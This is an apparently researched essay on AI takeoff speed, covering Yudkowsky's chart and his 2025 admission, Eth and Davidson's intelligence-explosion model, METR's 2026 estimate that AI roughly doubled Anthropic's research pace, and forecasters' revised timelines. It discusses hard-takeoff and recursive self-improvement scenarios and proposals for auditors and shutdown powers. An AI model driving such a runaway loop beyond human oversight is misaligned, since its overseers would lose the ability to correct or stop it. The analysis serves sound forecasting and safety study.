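The two statements are consistent, because machines with nearly identical designs can perform very differently. A car with a blocked fuel line is almost the same as one that can do 200 kilometres an hour, and engineers whose first car could only crawl might still need years to reach that speed. The ten-gene argument shows that people differ little in design, but not how much work it takes to get an AI from one person's ability to another's.

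### The admission

In late summer 2025, an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism."

Yudkowsky also defended himself, writing that this was one of the few places where his peers had managed to propose a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He presumably meant the bet with Christiano on the mathematics olympiad, which results from OpenAI and Google had settled in July. He added that "this" was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

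Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. Yudkowsky did not say which period he was measuring, but it may have been the roughly five years between GPT-3 and the olympiad golds. Five years is a short part of the history of AI, but it is much longer than the "weeks or hours" he wrote of in 2008, although he was then describing what an AI would do once it could improve itself.

The bet supports him less than he implied. He had given an AI gold by 2025 only a 16% chance, so he too had thought it unlikely. An olympiad gold medallist is still a long way from Einstein. The win does show that AI crossed part of the range in mathematics sooner than Christiano had thought probable, which is the kind of error the chart was meant to warn against.

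When AI reached each level also matters. A LessWrong reader had earlier said that GPT-4 had passed the village idiot and concluded that Einstein was overdue. If the starting point is o1 instead, only about a year had passed when Yudkowsky replied. Because these models' abilities are so uneven, we can't use a single line from mouse to Einstein to choose between the dates.

### What the chart was about

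Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and once worked at MIRI, posted the exchange on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and those around him being badly wrong about how AI would go. As far as he knew, they had "totally failed to publicly reckon with it" for eight years. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had got it wrong and how the correction changed Yudkowsky's views on the rest of the problem.

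Adam Scholl replied that both Shlegeris and Yudkowsky confused him. He understood the essay to mean that people can infer little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences in intelligence they are used to, and he thought nothing that had happened since bore on that. Shlegeris agreed at once, saying he had been sloppy and had unreasonably read Yudkowsky as admitting an error about how long or how hard it would be to get from one level of intelligence to another. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have misread himself in the same way.

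Yudkowsky then joined the thread and told Shlegeris there was nothing to take back. He confirmed he had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He said he had not thought either of them was talking about intelligence above Einstein's level.

Even if his defenders are right that the 2008 essay never mentions time, Yudkowsky did hold the belief about time that people had read into it. He was wrong about the speed of AI progress through the human range, and he said so himself when others were offering him a way to deny it.

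The size of Yudkowsky's error depends on what he had believed. One participant, who had also worked at MIRI, remembered a far stronger claim than "a few years": that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This participant argued that many predictions people around MIRI made at the time make sense only if they believed this. Another quoted Scott Alexander's old illustration of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. This person thought newcomers to the debate do not realise how fast a takeoff people used to have in mind.

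Several others thought it was too early to call the chart a mistake. One argued that the best language model barely reasoned until December 2024, that two AI systems had won olympiad gold eight months later, and that the chart would have aged very well if AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years. Another said that even ten more years, with an AI winter and two theoretical breakthroughs along the way, would be "damn close to a vertical curve". That is true on a scale that starts with amoebas, but it doesn't support the claim that people will get no useful time with systems near their own level, which is why safety researchers cared about the chart.

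### Whether language models test it

Thane Ruthenis defended the chart. He agreed that AI had not done what people expected from it, but blamed the type of AI. He argued that language models quickly reach a roughly human level by imitating human writing, then slow down because a company can easily scrape ordinary people's writing from the internet but would find it very hard to assemble an equally large collection by geniuses. The distance between a dull person and a clever one may therefore be small, and look large only because of the supply of examples. He still expected something like the chart once somebody built a true AGI.

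Greenblatt replied that he could see no slowdown. Measures such as time horizons had kept advancing smoothly after the years when companies were rapidly scaling up training on text, and if anything they had sped up. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

Ruthenis said he was thinking of progress within a single training run, where a model goes from random numbers to roughly human level in months simply by using more computing power. Each advance after that needs new research by people. In the FOOM scenario, one training process goes from nothing through human level to superintelligence without stopping. Another participant said the two men probably agreed about the growth rates but were looking at different spans of time. The rise to human level is a leap over one training run but part of a steady trend over ten years of models.

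The history of chess gives some evidence on the imitation theory, because the classic chess programs did not learn by copying people. Programmers wrote rules for judging positions and let the machine search ahead. Chess 4.7 played at the level of a strong tournament player in 1978, the best machine played at grandmaster level by about 1990, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Chess programs took nearly two decades to cross the upper part of the human range without imitating people.

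Go fits the chart better. Programs stayed at the level of a casual player for about twenty years. Then a new search method made them strong, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Most strong players had been sure it would lose. How quickly AI crosses the human range seems to depend on the game and the method, so the similarity of human brains isn't enough to predict it.

Other participants tried to separate knowledge from intelligence. One suggested that a system of middling intelligence can compensate with huge amounts of knowledge, and that language models compete with people this way despite needing far more examples to learn anything. On this view, performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, so AI would take longer to cross the human range than the old arguments implied. A supporter added that a person improves much more than an AI does from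 playing 1,000 games of chess or Go.

The reply was that researchers have hardly tried to make game-playing AIs learn from few games, because an AI can easily generate more games by playing against itself. Game-playing networks are also around 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain by a very rough count. Larger networks learn more from the same data. The comparison with people therefore can't show that AI lacks some essential ingredient.

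Ruthenis's theory may be correct, but if language models are the wrong type of AI to test the chart, their successes can't support it either. Yudkowsky cited the olympiad bet in his own defence, and he won it because of language models. A defender of the chart can't both count the medal in its favour and set aside the slow years since GPT-4.

Another participant thought the essay looked prescient in places, since the difference between a weaker model such as Meta's Llama 4 and GPT-5 comes down to tweaks on a common design, much as Yudkowsky had described the difference between the village idiot and Einstein. They also predicted from the chart that the hardware and energy behind the best models of 2025 would be enough to train and run a superintelligence if people knew how. In their view, forecasts that extend trend lines instead imply that progress needs ever more chips, which would make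 it surprising that developers can now match the original GPT-4 with far fewer resources.

Future systems could confirm the prediction. The contrast is less convincing, because forecasters like Davidson already count better algorithms as part of the trend.

### Whether takeoff has begun

Scholl's second objection applies to both Sacks and Shlegeris. He recalled that the old debate was mostly about how fast progress would be with AI far more advanced than any that exists. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff by how long world output takes to double, and AI had not yet made a discernible difference to world output. Takeoff in that sense had not started, so there had been little chance to learn whether it would be slow.

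He was right about Christiano's test. But part of Yudkowsky's view had been tested, because his chart, as he now read it, implied something about the approach to takeoff, and that implication had held up poorly. A view whose main prediction is about an event can still lose some credit if it led people to expect the wrong things beforehand.

Someone else thought takeoff had begun in a form that nobody had modelled. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, programs arrived that fell short of AGI but had abilities most people would once have taken as proof of it. These programs were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

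The reply to this used Christiano's own words to argue against the gradual view. He had expected AI that could bring perhaps 50% annual growth to exist for years before AI that could bring 100%, so that the most powerful systems would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". In 2025 the world plainly had not changed that much. Anyone who believed that takeoff was already under way, or would come as early as in *AI 2027*, was therefore describing a takeoff that Christiano would call fast. The person making this argument did not expect takeoff that early.

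This is a good argument, and it counts most against gradualists who expect AGI soon. The smooth benchmark curves they cite don't weaken it, because Christiano's claim was about how much the world changes before the last step. The later AGI comes, the more time the economy has to change first, and the more plausible his version of gradual takeoff becomes.

One participant reread part of the 2021 chat between Christiano and Yudkowsky to see who had done better. They put Christiano mildly ahead, because he had expected more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother improvement in coding. But Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia's shares, and Yudkowsky had won the olympiad bet. They added that the chat was hard to score, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions. In the thread, Yudkowsky explained what he had meant but did not answer Shlegeris's question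 about what the mistake changed in the rest of his view.

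## Evidence in 2026 that AI speeds up AI research

In 2025 Adam Scholl could reasonably say that takeoff had not started, so nobody had learned much about how fast it would be. All the measurements until then, from arithmetic tests to time horizons, showed what AI could do but not whether it was speeding up the development of the next AI. Yudkowsky's FOOM scenario depends on that feedback loop.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and METR began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Their estimates differ, and economists disagree about whether this feedback loop can lead to runaway progress.

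### When a feedback loop speeds itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out what runaway progress would require. (Tom Davidson had estimated a three-year takeoff in 2023.) They imagine AI that can do the whole cycle of AI research and development (R&D), from choosing a question to training an improved system, and ask what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed and only the software improved.

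Companies could run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would first make a single jump to a much faster pace than today's. Whether it would then keep getting faster depends on *r*, the number of times software ability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done on the software so far) doubles. Doubling that effort makes the software 2.3 times as good if *r* is 1.2, but only 1.6 times as good if *r* is 0.7.

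Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as good also does twice as much research each month. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*). At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and at *r* = 0.7 about 35% more. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes three months.

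| *r* | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 43 months | 13 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | about a month | 19 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 4 days | 10 months |

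Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. When *r* is above 1, the loop accelerates without a jump until it meets some limit the formula leaves out. At *r* = 1.2, the first three doublings take about eight months, compared with nine at *r* = 1, and nobody could tell the two apart with the available measurements.

A loop with *r* below 1 slows down, but software can still improve a great deal first. Suppose software had been doubling in ability every year, and handing all the research to AI made the work ten times as fast. With *r* at 0.7, the first doubling would take about five weeks. Eight doublings would pass before one took longer than a year, and together they would take a little under three years. Software would improve 256-fold in that time, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace.

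Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which would put *r* above 1. They also examined two things that could stop the loop. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months, however capable the researchers are.

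The shortage of computing power for experiments is the more serious problem, because it also affects their estimate. Researchers had more computing power every year in the period they studied, which caused some of the progress. If it caused half, an apparent *r* of 1.2 would really be 0.6 once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more of them over time. That helps with small experiments, but it helps less if researchers can learn what they need only by testing an idea at the size of the largest models.

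### Automation shares, code counts and surveys

Anthropic's automation index measures the share of its AI research that Claude does with only high-level human supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports a share of 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Claude's share of the work has risen steeply, but that share differs from the speed-up. If Claude does 26% of the work and people do the other 74% at their usual pace, the same staff get through 1/0.74 times as much as before, or 35% more. For a tenfold gain this way, Claude would have to do 90% of the work. The index leaves out any help Claude gives people with the rest.

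OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. GovAI describes these systems as completing such tasks routinely. That is hard to reconcile with the 35% success rate that OpenAI reported for October on tasks of four to eight hours. The most likely explanation is that the claim covers clearly specified tasks, while staff often assign vaguer ones. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

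Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implied for a researcher's total output. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled it, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

A standard formula in economics shows how much that proviso matters. It estimates the growth in output by raising the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding is a third of a researcher's work, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But AI tends to write more lines than a person would, and if half of them are padding, output is only about 1.6 times what it was.

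*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gives a similar figure based on judgment. It estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 some months later.

People's own estimates of their speed are usually higher, but we have good reason to doubt them. In a trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less. METR thinks the gain may be much larger among the people and tasks that selection kept out of the trial.

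In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people typically reported that AI tools let them work three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time METR's trial had found programmers working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results may be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution about self-reports. That caution applies most to informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

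### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence came from METR, an outside organization whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

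METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team held this view, but some disagreement remained.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that the last finished training in September or October.

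The unreleased models explain why Epoch's public index showed no acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models also account for much of the difference between METR's estimate and the one in the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.7, before METR added data from newer models.

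Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR gave for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their results a poor guide to Anthropic's. These explanations have opposite implications for how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, and the public evidence is not enough to decide between them.

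METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This answers an objection Todd raised in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He thought it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. But the acceleration METR found did not happen with a fixed supply of chips, as in Eth and Davidson's scenario. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, and the speedup from AI came in addition to that growth.

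Other causes are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people, not AI, invented. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

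### What 80% of an acceleration amounts to

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. In headlines this is easily mistaken for AI doing 80% of the research, or for progress being 80% faster. It is neither. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before because of AI, and the remaining 0.18 would have other causes. The same 80% gives very different results for METR's other figures:

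| Total pace, compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Pace with AI's 80% alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of what would not surprise METR | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.72 |
| 3 | High end of what would not surprise METR | 2.6 |

METR's and Anthropic's estimates differ less than the news reports suggested. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. A month earlier, its public risk report had put AI's contribution at "not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That statement would be accurate if AI made research about 1.7 times as fast.

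METR still thought the wording was misleading. According to Brinsa, the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a value above 2 as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

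The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic has promised to react at certain levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report together with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

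In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. METR estimated that such a speedup had happened by the autumn.

Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR treated the 12-fold claims in the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. If the polls were even roughly right, they would count against the explosion theory, because staff who work 12 times as fast but produce less than twice the progress must be limited by something else,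 most obviously computers.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are believable, but the first also protects Anthropic's business, and its shares went on sale weeks later. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.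 Its finding is good evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but much weaker evidence of how large the speedup is.

### Rising costs and diminishing returns

In a September guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam argued that no explosion was imminent. According to the blog's summary, he said OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He expected each gain in AI ability to bring a smaller speed-up than the last, because research has diminishing returns, and said that going faster would require exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

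METR's report two months later weakens the last point because it included models that Naam could not have seen. The other points still hold, though the first applies more to the autumn of 2026 than to the following years. OpenAI's agents were getting better at longer tasks quite quickly.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made the economic argument in more detail. They accepted that AI progress has accelerated but showed that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

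Their first finding is compatible with a runaway. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling takes more work than the last at every value of *r*. At *r* = 1.2, where the loop accelerates, it takes 78% more. The loop slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before, because each doubling also doubles the supply of researchers. Both sides should therefore expect the work needed for progress to rise, and they disagree about how steeply.

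Even a steep rise in price would be hard to interpret. Companies have been spending more on chips as well as on people, and some of the extra cost is for larger training runs, which produce progress without new ideas. To find *r*, one would have to separate this spending from spending on finding new ideas, and the companies publish too little for outsiders to do that. Garicano and Imas have the stronger argument on one point. In past technologies, ideas have almost always become harder to find, so anyone who expects AI research to be an exception needs to explain why.

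METR's result doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1, because a doubled pace is compatible with either. It measures how much faster research became as AI did more of it, not whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade once AI did all of it.

### The case for taking an explosion seriously

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the tasks at which AI has improved fastest because a computer can check the results. When a computer can check the answers and give the AI thousands of rounds of practice, he says, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem (a famous math problem with a million-dollar prize) in 88 hours in 2026.

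He expects a large gain in speed to follow. Today's AIs work about ten times as fast as people and need no nights or weekends off, so he estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a full week of 168 hours is about four times as long as a 40-hour working week.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks because a program can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, while researchers can test some ideas about training only by training a large model, which can take months and a great deal of money. AI should therefore first master the parts of research with quick feedback, such as writing faster code or improving small models. It should learn to choose which expensive experiments to run later, since models did worst at this kind of judgment on METR's tests.

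The GovAI paper, published on 28 September, has a broader group of authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn of its dangers, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that copying AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and the limits set by tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months or less.

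They claim that an explosion could happen, which is weaker than forecasting that it will. Economists like Garicano and Imas could accept much of it and still think an explosion unlikely. The support of senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic who signed the paper is still notable, because they know what the redacted evidence looks like at their own companies. They have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they asked for rules that would restrict those products. The paper calls for auditors inside the companies, reports on how much research AI does, a limit on how fast capabilities improve and the means to shut down risky experiments.

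The authors also warn that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The doubling in pace that METR estimates is probably too small to do that, so the close race that reassured David Sacks in 2025 could continue for now.

According to Noahpinion, the debate over an intelligence explosion is probably not worth having. The blog argues that if some threshold exists, halving the pace of AI progress would only delay reaching it, perhaps from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. It also argues that even without an explosion, ordinary progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within a few years, and that there is no obvious reason to think this would be less dangerous.

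The arithmetic is fair, but the argument understates how useful a few years would be to safety researchers. Those who share Christiano's view want to practise on weaker systems first, so takeoff speed matters to them mostly because it affects whether they get two years with those systems or two months.

### A doubled pace and the predictions of 2021

In 2021, Christiano imagined the pace of research doubling repeatedly, with each doubling quicker than the last. METR's estimate for October 2026 looks very much like the first of these doublings, with people still directing the work. But Christiano also expected revenue and world output to be much larger by this stage, and they have not kept up with the research.

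The partial speedup of AI research should count modestly in favour of a smooth takeoff, because Christiano's view required research to speed up gradually first, while Yudkowsky's only allowed for it. Yudkowsky expected FOOM only once AIs beat people at building AI, and according to METR they do not yet. Now that AI has begun to help improve AI, a short takeoff is also more likely than it was, whichever of the two views one held. Davidson's 2023 model combines a gradual speedup with a short takeoff.

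If the pace first doubled in October 2026, then on Christiano's schedule it should be four times the old pace by about April 2027 and eight times by July. Mowshowitz, extrapolating similarly, thinks fully automated research may be less than a year away. Naam and the economists would expect the second doubling to take longer than the first. To see which happened, METR would again need access to unreleased models, because the public ones had shown no change of pace even as Anthropic's internal scores pulled ahead.

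## Who changed their forecasts by late 2026, and who did not

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had announced much earlier dates for AI that can do research without people, but fewer of them had changed their view of how sudden takeoff would be.

In February, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that this distinction matters more than it used to. A decade earlier, people who argued about AI risk mostly disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. By 2026, even many people who worried little about catastrophe expected AGI within ten years. She suspected that they were calm because they thought AGI would take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposed measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as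 batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. People who agree on the date of AGI could answer anything from two to a hundred, and those at opposite ends of that range would disagree about most other things.

Before ChatGPT, an essay had changed people's views of takeoff more than any event had. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that Christiano's 2018 essay seemed to have been influential in changing views among effective altruists. He said many of them, himself included, had become more sceptical of the classic arguments about AI risk.

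### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts regularly, so its changes of mind have dates. Its milestones differ, however. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is one for which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones work without AI. These are the successive median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group:

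| When | Milestone | His median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 | – |
| Later in 2025 | Superintelligence | 2029 | A METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Little change |
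| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez gives the reason for the second row. For the fourth, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, which alone brings the date forward by about six months.

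Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, *AI 2027*. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario had AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

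In August the group's forecasts moved only slightly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had relied on METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to estimate and extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, with revenue as another guide.

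Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) after METR's report. All of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything would exist before 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

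They calculated, as the figures in METR's report imply, that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This requires making each employee more than 1.7 times as productive, because computing power and other constraints also limit progress. In the scenario, AI did not provide this speed-up until five months later. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

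In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, but it assumes that the model was right and an unlikely future happened. The model had given this outcome a probability below 4%, which is also reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in it but reached no firm conclusion.

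The forecast is very sensitive to METR's number. Suppose AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, so that the extra pace due to AI was 0.2, and that this extra keeps doubling at whatever rate it did between May and November. The table gives the date at which AI would be making progress ten times as fast, for the four values that follow from METR's different figures:

| Speed-up due to AI, November 2026 | Which of METR's figures | Extra pace doubles every | Progress is ten times as fast in |
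|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | Low end | 23 months | 2036 |
| 1.32 | All developers' models included | 9 months | Mid-2030 |
| 1.72 | Main estimate | 3 months | Late 2027 |
| 2.6 | High end | 2 months | Spring 2027 |

This extrapolation from two points is cruder than anything the group published, but it shows why one report could change the group's forecasts so much, and how easily a revision could reverse the change. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the second row is correct, he was almost right and had little reason to be surprised.

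The November change mainly affected the timeline, since *AI 2027* had always described a short takeoff, but it also bears on takeoff. In July AI's measured abilities were behind the scenario, and by November its contribution to research was ahead of it. If both measurements are right, a given level of ability speeds up research more than the group had assumed, which strengthens the feedback loop. The group concluded that each additional point on Epoch's index must recently have added more to the speed-up than the one before.

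### Dwarkesh Patel and the argument from mathematics

Patel changed his view of takeoff as well as his dates. He had spent a year and a half arguing that AI was less useful than it seemed because it could not learn on the job. In August, he and Greenblatt discussed in an interview whether enough of AI research can be checked for AI to learn to do it. By mid-October, three weeks before METR's report, he was telling Tyler Cowen that systems matching humans in every kind of thinking were a couple of years away. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him describing an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee claimed to have inside information but would not say what it was.

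Patel (2026) set out his new forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He also expected automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He wrote that he had not believed this a couple of months earlier.

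Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Within about a year, AI went from proving only what school olympiad contestants can prove to settling questions that professionals had worked on for decades, including a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved the Millennium problem without those abilities. He also thought the objection mattered less in AI research, because mathematicians value a theorem mostly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is happy with a training recipe that works, even if nobody knows why.

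His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had told him that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. If progress often comes from persistently combining known ideas, AI should be very good at it.

The transformer is a weaker example than it looks. Its ingredients were available in 2015, but so were many others that led nowhere, and the right ones are easy to pick out afterwards, as Yudkowsky observed about precursors in general. Finding a combination that works takes experiments, and a shortage of computers may limit those more than a shortage of ideas does. Patel's evidence that AI was already helping is also limited. He reported that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from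 using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer, but this measures only their use of AI, and nobody has measured how much faster they made discoveries.

Mathematics is the best example so far of AI passing quickly through the top of the human range. A little over a year after reaching gold-medal level at the olympiad, AI solved a problem that no one had been able to solve. That is a short time even by the standard of Yudkowsky's chart, and Christiano had expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks.

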